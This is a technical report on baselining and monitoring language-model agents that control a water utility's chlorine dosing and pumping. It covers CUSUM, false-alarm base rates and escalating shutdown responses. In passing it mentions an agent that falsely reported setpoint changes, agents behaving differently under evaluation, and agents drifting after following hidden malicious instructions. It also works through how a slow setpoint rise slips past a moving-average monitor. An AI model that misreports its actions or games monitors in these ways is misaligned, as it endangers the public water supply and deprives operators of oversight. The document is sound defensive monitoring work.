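| Agent | Tool calls, command sizes, timing, data sources, stated goals, model version | A command from someone else using the agent's credentials |

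### Engineering rules and learned patterns

Engineers can write a baseline as a list of rules, or software can learn one from past data. The reason to learn one is that good models of a plant are hard to write. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) attributes this difficulty to the close interaction between control software and complex physical processes. It tested learned models on records from SWaT, a small working treatment plant in Singapore that produces about 19 litres a minute and exists for security research.

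A learned baseline can cover hundreds of signals that nobody has time to write rules for, but in water networks it can miss small faults. Learned detectors summarise normal behaviour by its largest variations, and *PIA* (2026) points out that in a water network these come from daily demand and from pumps switching on and off. A chlorine fault that shifts a reading by a few per cent can go undetected because the daily cycle is many times larger.

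*PIA* uses a short list of physical relations instead. An engineer with no background in machine learning can review the list before the plant uses it, and can trace a false alarm to the relation that caused it. If a new pipe makes one relation wrong, the engineer replaces only that relation.

| | Written from engineering rules | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only relations somebody thought of, though these can hold in conditions nobody has recorded | Every recorded signal, but reliably only in recorded conditions |
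| Explainability | The alarm names a relation and the equipment involved | Often a score, which staff have to interpret |
| Upkeep | An engineer revises the affected rule | New data, retraining and a new test |

The division is less strict in practice, because software can also find the rules. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) looks for tank balances by testing which flow meters best explain the changes in a tank's level, and keeps any equation that explains at least 60 per cent of the variation. It then measures the equation's errors on clean data it had set aside, and sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the value that only one error in a thousand exceeds. If that value were 0.2 cubic metres a minute for the utility's tank, the tolerance would be 0.3. The 60 per cent minimum is lenient, since an equation that barely passes leaves two-fifths of the variation unexplained and may need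 a very wide tolerance.

Language models can also propose rules. In *INVARLLM* (2024), statistical checks on SWaT data accepted five of the first nine candidates. One borderline rule scored 0.348, below the threshold of 0.386, because it left out the flows from other connected pipes. When the researchers added those flows, it scored 0.712.

*PIA* also had an AI agent draw up its relations, giving it different information each time. With only a description of the plant, the agent wrote sensible relations that were too loose for the real network. With only the plant's signals, stripped of their names, it wrote tighter relations that detected attacks nearly as well as those it wrote with all the information. Adding the description mainly made the relations readable, so that alarms could identify the equipment under attack. The language model was used only to design the relations, which stayed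 fixed while the detector ran.

For the water utility, rules work well for defining the normal behaviour of the tank and the chlorine balance. The baseline for the agent has to come mostly from data, because no physical law determines how often a language model checks the temperature.

### Recording the dosing agent's first winter

The utility starts with an inventory. CISA and its partners advise operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them. For the dosing agent, the inventory includes the model, its instructions and memory, the program that runs it, the sensors it reads, the gateway and the dosing controller. It also includes easily forgotten items, such as a daily water-quality report that copies the agent's figures.

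The agencies recommend testing an AI system on dedicated test equipment first, then on a realistic copy that includes real hardware, and only then in production. The tests before production find many faults, but a simulated town doesn't use water exactly as the real one does. The utility therefore builds the baseline during a commissioning period, when the agent reads live data but only makes recommendations. At one recommendation an hour, the agent makes 2,184 in 13 weeks. For each one, staff record what the agent read, which tools it called, what it proposed and why, and whether the operator agreed.

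Thirteen weeks from January cover only cold water, and chlorine behaves differently in summer. A simple model of its decay is

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−kt)

where C₀ is the concentration leaving the plant, t the time in the pipes, and k a rate that rises with temperature. Suppose the furthest tap is 24 hours away and needs 0.3 milligrams per litre. If k is 0.03 per hour in winter, the plant has to dose 0.3 × e^0.72 = 0.62. If k is 0.05 in summer, it has to dose 0.3 × e^1.2 = 1.0. A baseline that pooled the whole year would accept 1.0 in January, about 60 per cent more than the town needs. The utility should sort its records by water temperature, because a cold June resembles April more than it resembles last June.

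The baseline also has to separate operating modes, such as normal pumping, night pumping, filter cleaning and running with one source out of service. Four modes and three temperature bands make 12 separate baselines. The first winter can fill at most four of them, and very unevenly. If filter cleaning takes an hour a week, it contributes only 13 of the 2,184 records. The agent could begin live control under normal pumping in cold water and continue to only make recommendations in all other conditions.

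Some records will come from faulty equipment. Suppose staff find on a Friday that dirt has built up on a chlorine analyser that last passed a check on Monday. They should label all records since that check as faulty, because nobody knows when the readings went wrong. These records should be left out of the baseline, but they are useful for testing it.

The utility can build the baseline from the first ten weeks and test it on the last three. Picking test hours at random would make the baseline look more accurate than it is, because consecutive hours are so similar that the test would contain near-duplicates of the training data. The last three weeks should mostly fit the baseline, but the week when the analyser was dirty should not.

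After the test, an engineer and the chief operator approve the result and give it a version number. Part of it might look like this:

| Item | Dosing agent, cold water, normal pumping |
|---|---|
| Setpoint | 0.58 to 0.66 mg/L |
| Changes | None in most hours; otherwise 0.01 or 0.02 mg/L |
| Timing | One decision an hour, within two minutes of the hour |
| Data sources | Flow, water temperature, two chlorine analysers, demand forecast |
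| Tools | Read plant data; propose a setpoint |
| Stated goal | At least 0.3 mg/L at the furthest tap |
| Valid for | One named version each of the model, instructions, tools and controller program |

The agent must not be able to edit this record. The utility should also expect the agent's behaviour to change somewhat when it takes control. During commissioning, operators correct its mistakes, so it rarely has to deal with the results of its own bad decisions. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guide, agents built on language models may also behave differently while they are being evaluated. The first weeks of live control therefore serve as a second recording period, during which the agent works within a narrow envelope. Comparing the two records shows how far the commissioning record can be trusted.

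### When the same input gives different outputs

A conventional controller gives the same output whenever its inputs and internal state are the same. Language models usually don't, because their engineers build in some randomness, as CISA and its partners explain. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide lists other causes of variation, including differences in the model's context and changes in the surroundings. A baseline for an agent that runs on a language model therefore has to describe a range of behaviour and how often each kind occurs.

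The utility can measure that range by giving the agent the same situation repeatedly. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) records the value of every tool-call parameter over five baseline runs, then compares later calls with them one parameter at a time. Five runs are enough to show which parameters vary a lot, but they can miss rarer behaviour. If the dosing agent asks for an excessive dose in 10 per cent of runs, the chance of missing this is 59 per cent (0.9⁵) with five runs and 4 per cent with 30. The utility can do these runs on a copy of the control system, so that a bad setpoint doesn't affect the water supply.

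*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes reducing all this to a single number, an Agent Stability Index built from 12 measures. These include how often the agent uses each tool, the order of its calls and the values it passes. The index is convenient on a dashboard, but the measures of tool use together carry only a quarter of the weight. If the dosing agent started requesting dangerous doses while its wording and reasoning stayed steady, the index would fall only modestly. A plant should therefore keep the individual measures visible, especially the size of the commands.

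A new model version invalidates the agent baseline, even if the provider calls the change minor. The process baseline remains valid because the water hasn't changed, and so does most of the network baseline. The utility can run the stored situations through the new version, compare the results and return the agent to making recommendations only until staff approve a new baseline. The utility has to know about the change to do this, so its contract should prevent the provider from replacing the model without notice. New instructions or tools require the same steps. The agent's memory is harder to handle because it changes during ordinary work, so the utility has to save copies of it and repeat the comparison regularly.

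The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends being able to return an agent to a version with known good behaviour. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the utility can return only to the fallback controller.

### Emergencies, drift and faults already in the record

An emergency that happens once in ten years has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a one-year record. CISA and its partners say that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in data and that doing so takes operators' expertise. The utility can add simulated bursts and contaminations, marked as simulated, and rules from staff who have dealt with real ones. Physical relations also help, because a mass balance still applies during a burst. If the pipe breaks between the pump's flow meter and the tank, the missing water shows up in the residual.

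When there are too few records of the current conditions, the monitoring software should report that no baseline exists instead of classifying the agent's behaviour as normal or abnormal, and the agent should go back to making recommendations. For example, a correct response to a burst main may look very strange compared with a year of records from quiet nights.

Updating the baseline automatically creates a different problem. Suppose the monitor compares each day's chlorine setpoint with the average of the previous 30 days and allows a difference of 0.1 milligrams per litre. The agent raises the setpoint by 0.005 a day. The average lags 15.5 days behind, so the difference settles at

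15.5 × 0.005 = 0.08

and the monitor never reacts. After 120 days the setpoint has risen by 0.6. The gateway's limits don't help either, because the agent adds only 0.15 a month and the monthly limit is 0.2. A fixed baseline with the same tolerance would catch the rise after three weeks.

A fixed baseline slowly becomes wrong as pumps wear and the town grows. CISA and its partners recommend continuously updating AI models with new plant data, partly to reduce false alarms. The utility can keep the first approved baseline and compare every proposed update with both that version and the latest one. Someone then has to explain the accumulated change before approving the update. Warmer water would explain a rise from 0.62 to 1.0, but not a rise of 0.6 at a constant temperature.

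Once staff discover drift, they have to find out when it began, because everything recorded since then is suspect. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) does this for software agents by tracing an agent's steps back to a run of steps that still served the original goal. It also lists the changes the agent made after that point. In its two examples, drift starts when an agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or email, or over-interprets a vague sub-goal. The utility could trace its setpoint records back in the same way, though the start of a drift of 0.005 a day would be hard to identify.

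The hardest fault to find is one that was there before recording began. Suppose the chlorine analyser read 20 per cent low throughout commissioning. Whenever it showed 0.62 milligrams per litre, the water contained 0.62 ÷ 0.8 = 0.775. The baseline would make this overdose look normal, and the lower dose after somebody replaced the analyser would look like a fault. Neither more data from the same analyser nor a relation learned from its readings would help, because the error is in all of them.

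Chlorine delivery records can reveal the error because they don't depend on the analyser. At an average flow of 4 cubic metres a minute, the plant treats 172,800 cubic metres of water in 30 days. Dosing it at 0.62 milligrams per litre would use 107 kilograms of chlorine, but the true dose uses 134, and the records would show the extra 27 kilograms. A laboratory test of a water sample would find the error sooner.

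The same mistake can happen with network baselines. A baseline recorded while the Triton attackers were inside the Saudi company's network would have included their traffic. A utility should check the recorded connections against its inventory and identify an owner and a reason for each one before accepting it as normal.

### Official guidance and the grid standard

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to maintain "a known good state or thresholds for safe behavior". Operators can then tell when the system needs maintenance or should be restored from a backup. As they gain experience, they can move from fixed limits to anomaly detection, which finds subtler faults. The agencies also want the AI to be identified separately from ordinary users and machines in the logs. Otherwise, its commands would be mixed up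 with everyone else's, and nobody could build a baseline for it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guide recommends rules or behavioural baselines that can trigger an alert or a pause, and several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against the logs. It also recommends comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved specification before the agent acts, to detect goal drift. If the dosing agent's working goal changed from protecting the furthest tap to using less chlorine, this check could stop it before it sent a command.

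That depends on the agent stating its real objective, so the guide also calls for comparing stated intentions with observed behaviour. In the *Narrow and Deep* experiment, such a comparison would have exposed the agent's false reports of setpoint changes. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs can be enormous and repetitive, and that tools may take actions the monitoring doesn't cover. Neither guidance document specifies how long to record behaviour or how to update the baseline without including drift in the agent's behaviour.

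The North American grid standard, CIP-015, is mandatory but narrower. In January 2023, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write rules for monitoring traffic inside the grid's protected networks. The first of the order's three objectives was for companies to develop baselines of that traffic. After industry feedback, NERC's drafters chose wording that doesn't require a baseline. *CIP-015-1* requires companies to collect network data, detect and evaluate anomalous activity, keep the relevant data until they have dealt with that activity, and protect the data from tampering. A documented baseline is only one example of acceptable evidence.

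"Anomalous" traffic here covers anything unexpected, undesired, unusual or undetermined, and NERC says it isn't necessarily hostile. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) warns that "baseline" can also cause confusion, because many people in the industry associate it with an older standard, CIP-010-4, which concerns how companies manage the configuration of their equipment.

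A wider version, CIP-015-2, will also cover systems that control or monitor electronic and physical access, such as firewalls and door-access servers, even when they are outside the protected network. NERC's board adopted it on 17 June 2026, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* from Ontario's grid operator (IESO, 2026). FERC approved it on 10 August, according to the Texas grid-reliability body's *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026). The dates below come from Coyne and from the phased schedule in Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*.

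| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | CIP-015-1 becomes enforceable, starting with control centres |
| 1 October 2029 | CIP-015-2 replaces it and adds the control centres' access systems |
| 1 October 2030 | The remaining medium-impact grid systems with outside network connections |
| 1 October 2031 | The access systems that belong to those remaining systems |

As of October 2026, neither version is enforceable. The standard also doesn't apply to water utilities. It is meant to find attackers and has no requirements specific to AI agents. Monitoring that fully complies with it could miss an agent that sends a harmful setpoint over its usual connection.

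NERC expects many false alerts until companies have tuned their systems. It considers it reasonable to suppress alerts, and sometimes data collection, during maintenance, storms and other disturbances. This gives staff fewer alerts to handle when they are busiest, but an agent is also most likely to meet unfamiliar conditions at those times. A utility with agents could suppress the alerts but keep collecting data, since it may have only one chance that year to learn how an agent behaves in a storm.

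## How a deviation is detected and acted on

A baseline predicts what each reading should be, and a monitor subtracts that prediction from the observed value to get the residual. If the chlorine analyser should show 0.62 milligrams per litre and shows 0.66, the residual is 0.04. Residuals are rarely zero even in a healthy plant, so the monitor also needs a measure of how much they normally vary. If these residuals have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 0.02, a residual of 0.04 is two standard deviations, and chance alone produces one at least that large, in either direction, about once in 22 readings.

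Most monitors follow many residuals at once. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, combine them into one score:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of residuals, μ is the list of their normal averages, and Σ describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. If the residual for chlorine is two standard deviations from its average and an unrelated residual for flow is one standard deviation from its own, the score is ½ × (4 + 1) = 2.5. The score normally averages 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

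### Small changes that last

A common alarm threshold for a single residual is three standard deviations, which for the chlorine means below 0.56 or above 0.68. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, this gives a false alarm once every 370 readings on average, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software maker SigmaXL. At one reading a minute, that is about every six hours.

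If a worn valve adds 0.02 milligrams per litre, or one standard deviation, each reading has only a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing the upper limit, so the alarm takes 44 minutes on average. The threshold applies to each reading separately, so a long run of slightly high readings doesn't trigger the alarm unless one of them crosses the limit.

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

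S = max(0, S + x − μ − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here x is the new reading and μ is the expected value. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero while the process is normal, and S never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later fault. *Statistical Process Control*, a university course (Bourazas, 2026), recommends setting k to half the shift that matters most, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. The table shows the calculation for the worn valve with h = 5. Everything except the reading is in standard deviations.

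| Minute | Reading (mg/L) | x − μ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 5.5: alarm |

None of these readings comes near 0.68. On average, the rule with k = 0.5 and h = 5 detects a shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 readings and gives a false alarm every 931 readings. At one reading a minute, that is 10.4 minutes to detection and about 15½ hours between false alarms. The rule detects only increases. Adding a second sum for decreases doubles the false alarms, to one every 465 minutes. SigmaXL notes that individual waits vary widely around these averages.

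| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average time to alarm, three-deviation threshold | Average time to alarm, CUSUM in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 min | 465 min |
| 0.5 | 155 min | 38 min |
| 1 | 44 min | 10.4 min |
| 2 | 6.3 min | 4.0 min |
| 4 | 1.2 min | 2.0 min |

The single threshold detects large, sudden faults faster, so plants often run both. For example, a stuck tank gauge upsets the mass balance so much during pumping that one reading is enough to cross the threshold.

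CUSUM also catches the slow drift that the moving average missed in the previous section, where the dosing agent raised the chlorine by 0.005 milligrams per litre a day. Suppose the monitor compares each day's average with a fixed expected value, again with a standard deviation of 0.02. Ignoring noise, S passes 5 on the eighth day, when the chlorine is only 0.04 too high, whereas the fixed tolerance of 0.1 took three weeks to detect the drift. The last day on which S was zero, here the second day, gives an estimate of when the drift began.

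All these figures assume that each reading is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of water. The water measured at 10.01 is mostly the same water as at 10.00, so one high reading tends to follow another, and S climbs even when there is no fault. In an example from Bourazas, k = 0.5 and h = 3.502 should produce a false alarm every 200 readings, but with a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings they produce one every 38. At one reading a minute, the utility would get a false alarm every 38 minutes instead of every 3 hours 20 minutes.

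The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are nearly independent. This restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection, because the faulty readings also shift the later predictions. With a correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the chlorine shrinks to about 0.58 of a standard deviation in the prediction errors. With h = 5, detection then takes about 28 minutes instead of 10.

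### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks the pump-scheduling agent once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. It raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks and has a 95 per cent chance of catching a real fault. If one real fault occurs in the year, the monitor produces

525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alarms and 0.95 real ones

on average. Only one alarm in about 554 is real, or 0.18 per cent. A better detector hardly helps if the improvement is in catching faults: raising 95 per cent to 100 changes the result to one in 527. Faults are so rare that the false alarms decide the outcome.

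CISA and its partners tell operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. They warn that false alarms distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further errors. One monitor that raises ten false alarms a week may be tolerable, but fifty of them, covering all the utility's pumps, valves and agents, would raise about 71 a day, or roughly one every 20 minutes. An operator who checked each one carefully would have time for little else.

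An alarm is much more likely to indicate a real fault if a second, independent detector also raises one. An alarm from the first detector is 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950 times as likely during a fault as during normal operation, so it raises the odds of a fault from 1 in 525,600 to about 1 in 553. An alarm from a second detector of the same quality multiplies the odds by another 950, to about 1.7 to 1, or a probability of 63 per cent. Requiring both alarms reduces false alarms to about one every two years, but it also lowers the chance of catching the fault from 95 to 90 per cent.

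This works only if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the first detector's false alarms have a cause, such as a maintenance job, that also sets off the second. The utility then gets about 53 joint false alarms a year, and only one joint alarm in 60 is real. For the chlorine dose, delivery records or a laboratory test would confirm an alarm better than a second model reading the same analyser.

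Waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm also reduces false alarms. By the approximation in Bourazas's course, raising the threshold h in the one-directional CUSUM from 5 to about 11.3 cuts them from 565 a year to one. A shift of one standard deviation then takes 23 minutes to detect instead of 10. Real readings have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the true improvement would be smaller. The extra 13 minutes hardly matter for slow faults but are too long for the tank, which overflows in five.

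### What tests on water plants found

Researchers have tested many detectors on SWaT, the small Singaporean treatment plant. The standard recording covers 51 sensors and actuators over 11 days. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and its operators carried out 41 attacks over the last four. About 12 per cent of the readings from those four days were recorded during attacks.

*Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) reports that its best network found 25 of 34 attacks and raised 7 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged readings that belonged to attacks, was 0.976. Its recall, the share of attack readings it flagged, was 0.696. Its F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), was 0.812.

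That precision depends on how common attacks are in the recording. If 12 per cent of the readings were attacks, the network wrongly flagged about 0.24 per cent of the normal ones. If the utility ran one check a minute with the same error rates and had one fault a year, it would get about 1,260 false alarms a year, and roughly one alarm in 1,800 would be real.

Many later scores are harder to interpret because they use point adjustment, a scoring method that counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. During a long attack, even a detector that guesses at random has many chances to flag a reading and get credit for the whole attack. The justification for the method is that one alert may be enough for an operator to act.

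Suppose every attack lasts 1,000 readings and a program flags one reading in 200 at random. It has a 99.3 per cent chance of flagging at least one reading in any given attack. Point adjustment then gives it a recall of 0.99, a precision of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.98. Without the adjustment, its F1 score is 0.01.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) proved that random anomaly scores can come close to a perfect F1 when attacks are long and results are point-adjusted, meaning that a whole attack counts as detected if any moment of it is flagged. It also found that random scores beat most of the leading published methods under this adjustment. On SWaT, a water-treatment dataset, the adjusted F1 scores of the published methods it compared had no useful relation to their unadjusted ones. Even without point adjustment, an untrained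 neural network did about as well as existing methods, partly because an attack that pushes sensor values up produces a large anomaly score whatever the model has learned.

Better scoring methods now exist. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested several on six collections of recordings and found that none rewarded random guessing in a single run. However, some were easy to inflate by making several random attempts and reporting the best one, and for one method three attempts were enough. Scores based on precision and recall over all thresholds were much harder to inflate this way.

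Recent results on SWaT still range widely. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports an F1 score of about 0.98 using only ten signals, with a model small enough for limited hardware. The detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scores 0.832 on SWaT but 0.615 on WADI, a small water distribution network. *PhaseNet++* (2026) rejects point adjustment and sets its threshold on normal data, but about a fifth of its test windows contain attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that the ranking of detectors can change with the metric, the tuning and how researchers divide the data. A higher score in one study therefore doesn't make its detector the better choice for a plant.

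Normal behaviour can also change between the recording and the test. Shi and colleagues set alarm thresholds so that about 1 per cent of readings in SWaT's normal training data exceeded them. In the later test period, four of five detectors flagged 78 to 80 per cent of the normal readings. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3 per cent. A monitor that flagged 80 per cent of readings at the utility would be in alarm for about 19 hours a day.

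Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, chose a false-positive rate based on the number of alarms a control room could handle. At one decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1 per cent means about three false alarms a day, and 1 per cent means 29. Blakely held 11 detectors to the lower rate and tested them on recordings from a simulated chemical process and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, with the same kinds of artificial attack added to both. The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged.

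| Attack | Real plant, classical statistics | Real plant, neural network | Simulator, classical statistics | Simulator, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artificial oscillation in the flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Old readings replayed in place of live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

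Results from the simulator did little to predict how badly some detectors would perform on the real plant. The classical methods held up best, but one of them, which looks for sudden changes, missed constant offsets entirely because a constant offset doesn't alter the differences between successive readings. A utility therefore needs detectors that measure different things.

No detector caught the replay, because old readings from normal operation look normal. If an attacker replays last night's tank level but leaves the flow meters alone, a mass balance can still expose the replay by comparing the change in level with the flow in and out. If the attacker replays everything the monitor reads, only a source outside that data can reveal it, such as the float switch or a person at the tank.

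Blakely added the attacks to recorded data, so the plant's controllers couldn't react to them, and none of the attacks adapted to a detector. The real plant was also steady almost throughout. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes its operation.

### Watching an agent's action log

A utility can also treat an agent's log as an instrument. Suppose the dosing agent normally skips the water-temperature reading before 2 per cent of its decisions, and the utility wants to know quickly if that rises to 20 per cent. Bourazas gives a version of CUSUM for such yes-or-no data. For these two rates, k is 0.081, so each skipped reading adds 0.919 to the sum and each normal decision subtracts 0.081. With an alarm threshold of h = 2, three skips within 12 decisions raise an alarm. At one decision an hour, the monitor would give a false alarm about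 every three months and detect the change in less than a day on average.

This method detects only changes that somebody thought to count. Researchers are developing broader detectors. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, divides them into those that use measurable signals in the log and those that have a language model judge the log's content. The content can reveal that a command doesn't fit the agent's stated reason for it. But a planted note that misleads the agent might also mislead a model that reads the agent's log.

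*TraceAegis* (2025) monitors only the inputs, outputs and order of an agent's tool calls, which a gateway can record. That suits a utility that rents its model and can't see the model's internal reasoning. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), which compares earlier detectors, reports an F1 score above 0.94 for TraceAegis but notes that it needs labelled templates for each situation. Another detector in the comparison, MindGuard, reaches an average precision of 94 to 99 per cent but needs access to the model's internal attention weights, which a provider may not share.

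Finding the step at which an agent went wrong is harder. *TrajAD* (2026) tests this by altering a step in a correct sequence of actions and letting the sequence continue from there. General-purpose models struggled to tell the altered sequences from normal ones, so *TrajAD* trains a specialised model. The aim is for an agent to return to the faulty step instead of starting again. The dosing agent could return to an earlier step in its plan, but that would not remove chlorine it has already added.

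These detectors are for agents doing general software work, and their scores don't show how many false alarms they would give at a plant. An agent that acts rarely would at least trigger fewer of them. If the dosing agent makes one decision an hour, or 8,760 a year, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent gives about nine false alarms a year, compared with 526 at one decision a minute.

### From a record to a stop

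An alarm that is probably false can still justify a cheap response. The utility can therefore increase the response as the evidence grows. For the pump-scheduling agent, the steps might be:

| Response | Evidence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A reading or tool call outside the usual range | The monitor saves the sensor data, the agent's log and the model version |
| Alert | One detector in alarm | An operator sees the observed value, the expected value and the time the change began |
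| Narrow the envelope | The same single alarm | The gateway limits pump flow to between 3 and 5 cubic metres a minute |
| Switch to the fallback controller | An independent detector agrees | The gateway blocks the agent, and the fallback controller holds the level steady |
| Stop the process | The level keeps rising, or the water reaches the float | The safety system closes the inlet valve and cuts the pumps' power |

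Narrowing the envelope can give an operator time to confirm the alarm. If the monitor reacts to the faulty pumping order after 60 seconds, the water is at 3.68 m and will overflow in another four minutes. Cutting the flow from 12 to 5 cubic metres a minute reduces the net inflow to 1, so the water would take about half an hour to rise the remaining 32 cm. In that time, the operator can read a second gauge or phone someone near the tank.

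The order of the steps can vary. A stuck gauge needs a different limit because the gateway can't rely on the level reading. Water at the float should stop the pumps at once, whatever the detectors show. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when an AI's performance or safety falls too low, but they leave each operator to choose the values.

### When to stop without asking

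The costs of the two possible mistakes determine how much evidence a response needs. Let p be the probability that a fault is real, F the cost of responding when nothing is wrong, and M the extra loss from ignoring a real fault instead of responding to it. Ignoring the alarm costs pM on average, and responding costs (1 − p)F. Responding is therefore better when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

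Suppose an overflow costs £50,000. Narrowing the envelope costs £20 in less efficient pumping and prevents half the loss on average, since it doesn't help against every fault. The fallback controller costs £200 and prevents the whole loss. Cutting the pumps' power also prevents the whole loss but costs £20,000, because the tank starts to empty and the town may lose pressure. M is the loss prevented minus the cost of the response.

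| Response | F | M | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the envelope | £20 | £24,980 | 0.08% |
| Switch to the fallback controller | £200 | £49,800 | 0.4% |
| Cut the pumps' power | £20,000 | £30,000 | 40% |

A single alarm has a 0.18 per cent probability of indicating a real fault, which justifies only narrowing the envelope. Narrowing it for 526 false alarms a year, at £20 each, costs about £10,500 and saves £23,750 on average. Switching to the fallback at every alarm would cost £105,000 in false responses and save less than half of that. Two independent alarms raise the probability to 63 per cent, which is enough to justify any of the three responses, but the fallback gives the same protection as cutting the power for a hundredth of the cost, so cutting the power makes sense only if the fallback fails.

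The result depends heavily on how often real faults occur, which nobody knows for a new agent. If the fault occurs once in five years instead of once a year, the probability that it is present after one alarm is only 0.04 per cent, which no longer justifies even the narrower envelope. After two independent alarms, the probability is 26 per cent, which justifies the fallback but not cutting the power.

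The same formula helps decide whether the response should wait for a person. M is then the damage done during the wait, assuming the person decides correctly. For the tank at full inflow, a ten-minute wait causes the whole overflow, so the response has to be automatic. For a chlorine dose that is 0.02 milligrams per litre too high, an hour's wait might do £50 of harm. With p at 63 per cent and a false switch costing £200, waiting costs an average of £32 and switching at once £74, so an operator should make the decision.

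Money is a poor measure when a fault could kill someone. Setting M very high would justify a stop at almost any alarm, and frequent false stops can also be dangerous. For such hazards the utility should start from the accident rate it can accept, as it did for the float and valve, and use the cost rule for the steps that come before those two.

### Is detection the weak point?

Ariel Parnes told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop, and the evidence largely supports this. A valve can close in a minute, but telling a bad pumping order from an ordinary one may take several readings and a second source of data. In some of the tests above, detectors missed an attack or raised alarms for most of the day. Parnes adds that a company also has to prove afterwards what the agent did, so it has reason to record even deviations that don't justify any other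 response.

Defenders of operating envelopes can reply that many dangers can be prevented without detecting a bad agent. The gateway blocks an order that would overfill the tank whether the agent is faulty, hacked or mistaken, and the float stops the pumps without any information about the agent. Neither has the monitor's base-rate problem, because high water is the danger itself rather than a sign of it.

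This answers the objection for hazards that engineers can define and measure, but it doesn't help when each command is within limits. Blakely also tested a simple limit alarm, which sounded only when a sensor reading left its permitted range. It never gave a false alarm, but it missed most kinds of attack until they became extreme. The dosing agent's envelope has the same gap, as the slow rise in chlorine showed.

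Slow harm leaves time for CUSUM, laboratory tests and an operator's judgement, so imperfect detection may be good enough. A command that can cause serious harm quickly while staying inside the envelope is harder to handle. A monitor that needs ten readings will not catch it in time, so the utility has to narrow the envelope in advance until such commands fall outside it. If that leaves the agent too little room to be useful, the agent should only make recommendations.

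## How failures spread between agents

Suppose the water utility's monitors raise alarms about all three agents on the same evening. One agent may have gone wrong and disrupted the other two, or all three may have gone wrong separately because their provider replaced their underlying model that afternoon. The alarms could look much the same in both cases, but the utility would have to respond differently.

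### Cascade or common cause

In a cascade, one failure causes the next, whereas common-cause failures share a source, such as one model or one power supply. To tell them apart, staff can ask whether the later failures would have happened if the first component had kept working. If the dosing agent failed only because of a bad order from the pump-scheduling agent, blocking the pump-scheduling agent early enough would have prevented the dosing failure. If both agents failed because of a faulty model update, blocking one would not have protected the other.

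Cutting or weakening the connections between agents limits a cascade. Making the agents different, for example by running them on models from different providers, protects against failures with a common cause. Neither measure replaces the other, because an agent can still act on a wrong output from an agent on a different model, and unconnected agents that share a model can still make the same mistake at the same time.

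Timing is an unreliable way to tell whether failures spread from agent to agent or had a common cause. Failures with a common cause often coincide, but if a provider updates one agent an hour, a faulty update makes the agents fail one after another, as they would in a cascade. Agents that exchange messages every second can fail in a cascade so fast that the log shows them failing together.

### Five channels

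The table lists the main ways in which trouble with one agent can become trouble with several.

| Channel | How the failure spreads | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Shared physical process | One agent changes the water, and the others respond | The pumps slow down, and the dosing agent has less water to treat |
| Messages and data | An agent acts on a wrong value from elsewhere | A demand forecast has a misplaced decimal point |
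| Shared models or updates | Several agents have the same flaw | A new model version misreads negative numbers in all three agents |
| Shared resources | One agent's demands leave too little for the others | Endless retries fill the command gateway's queue |
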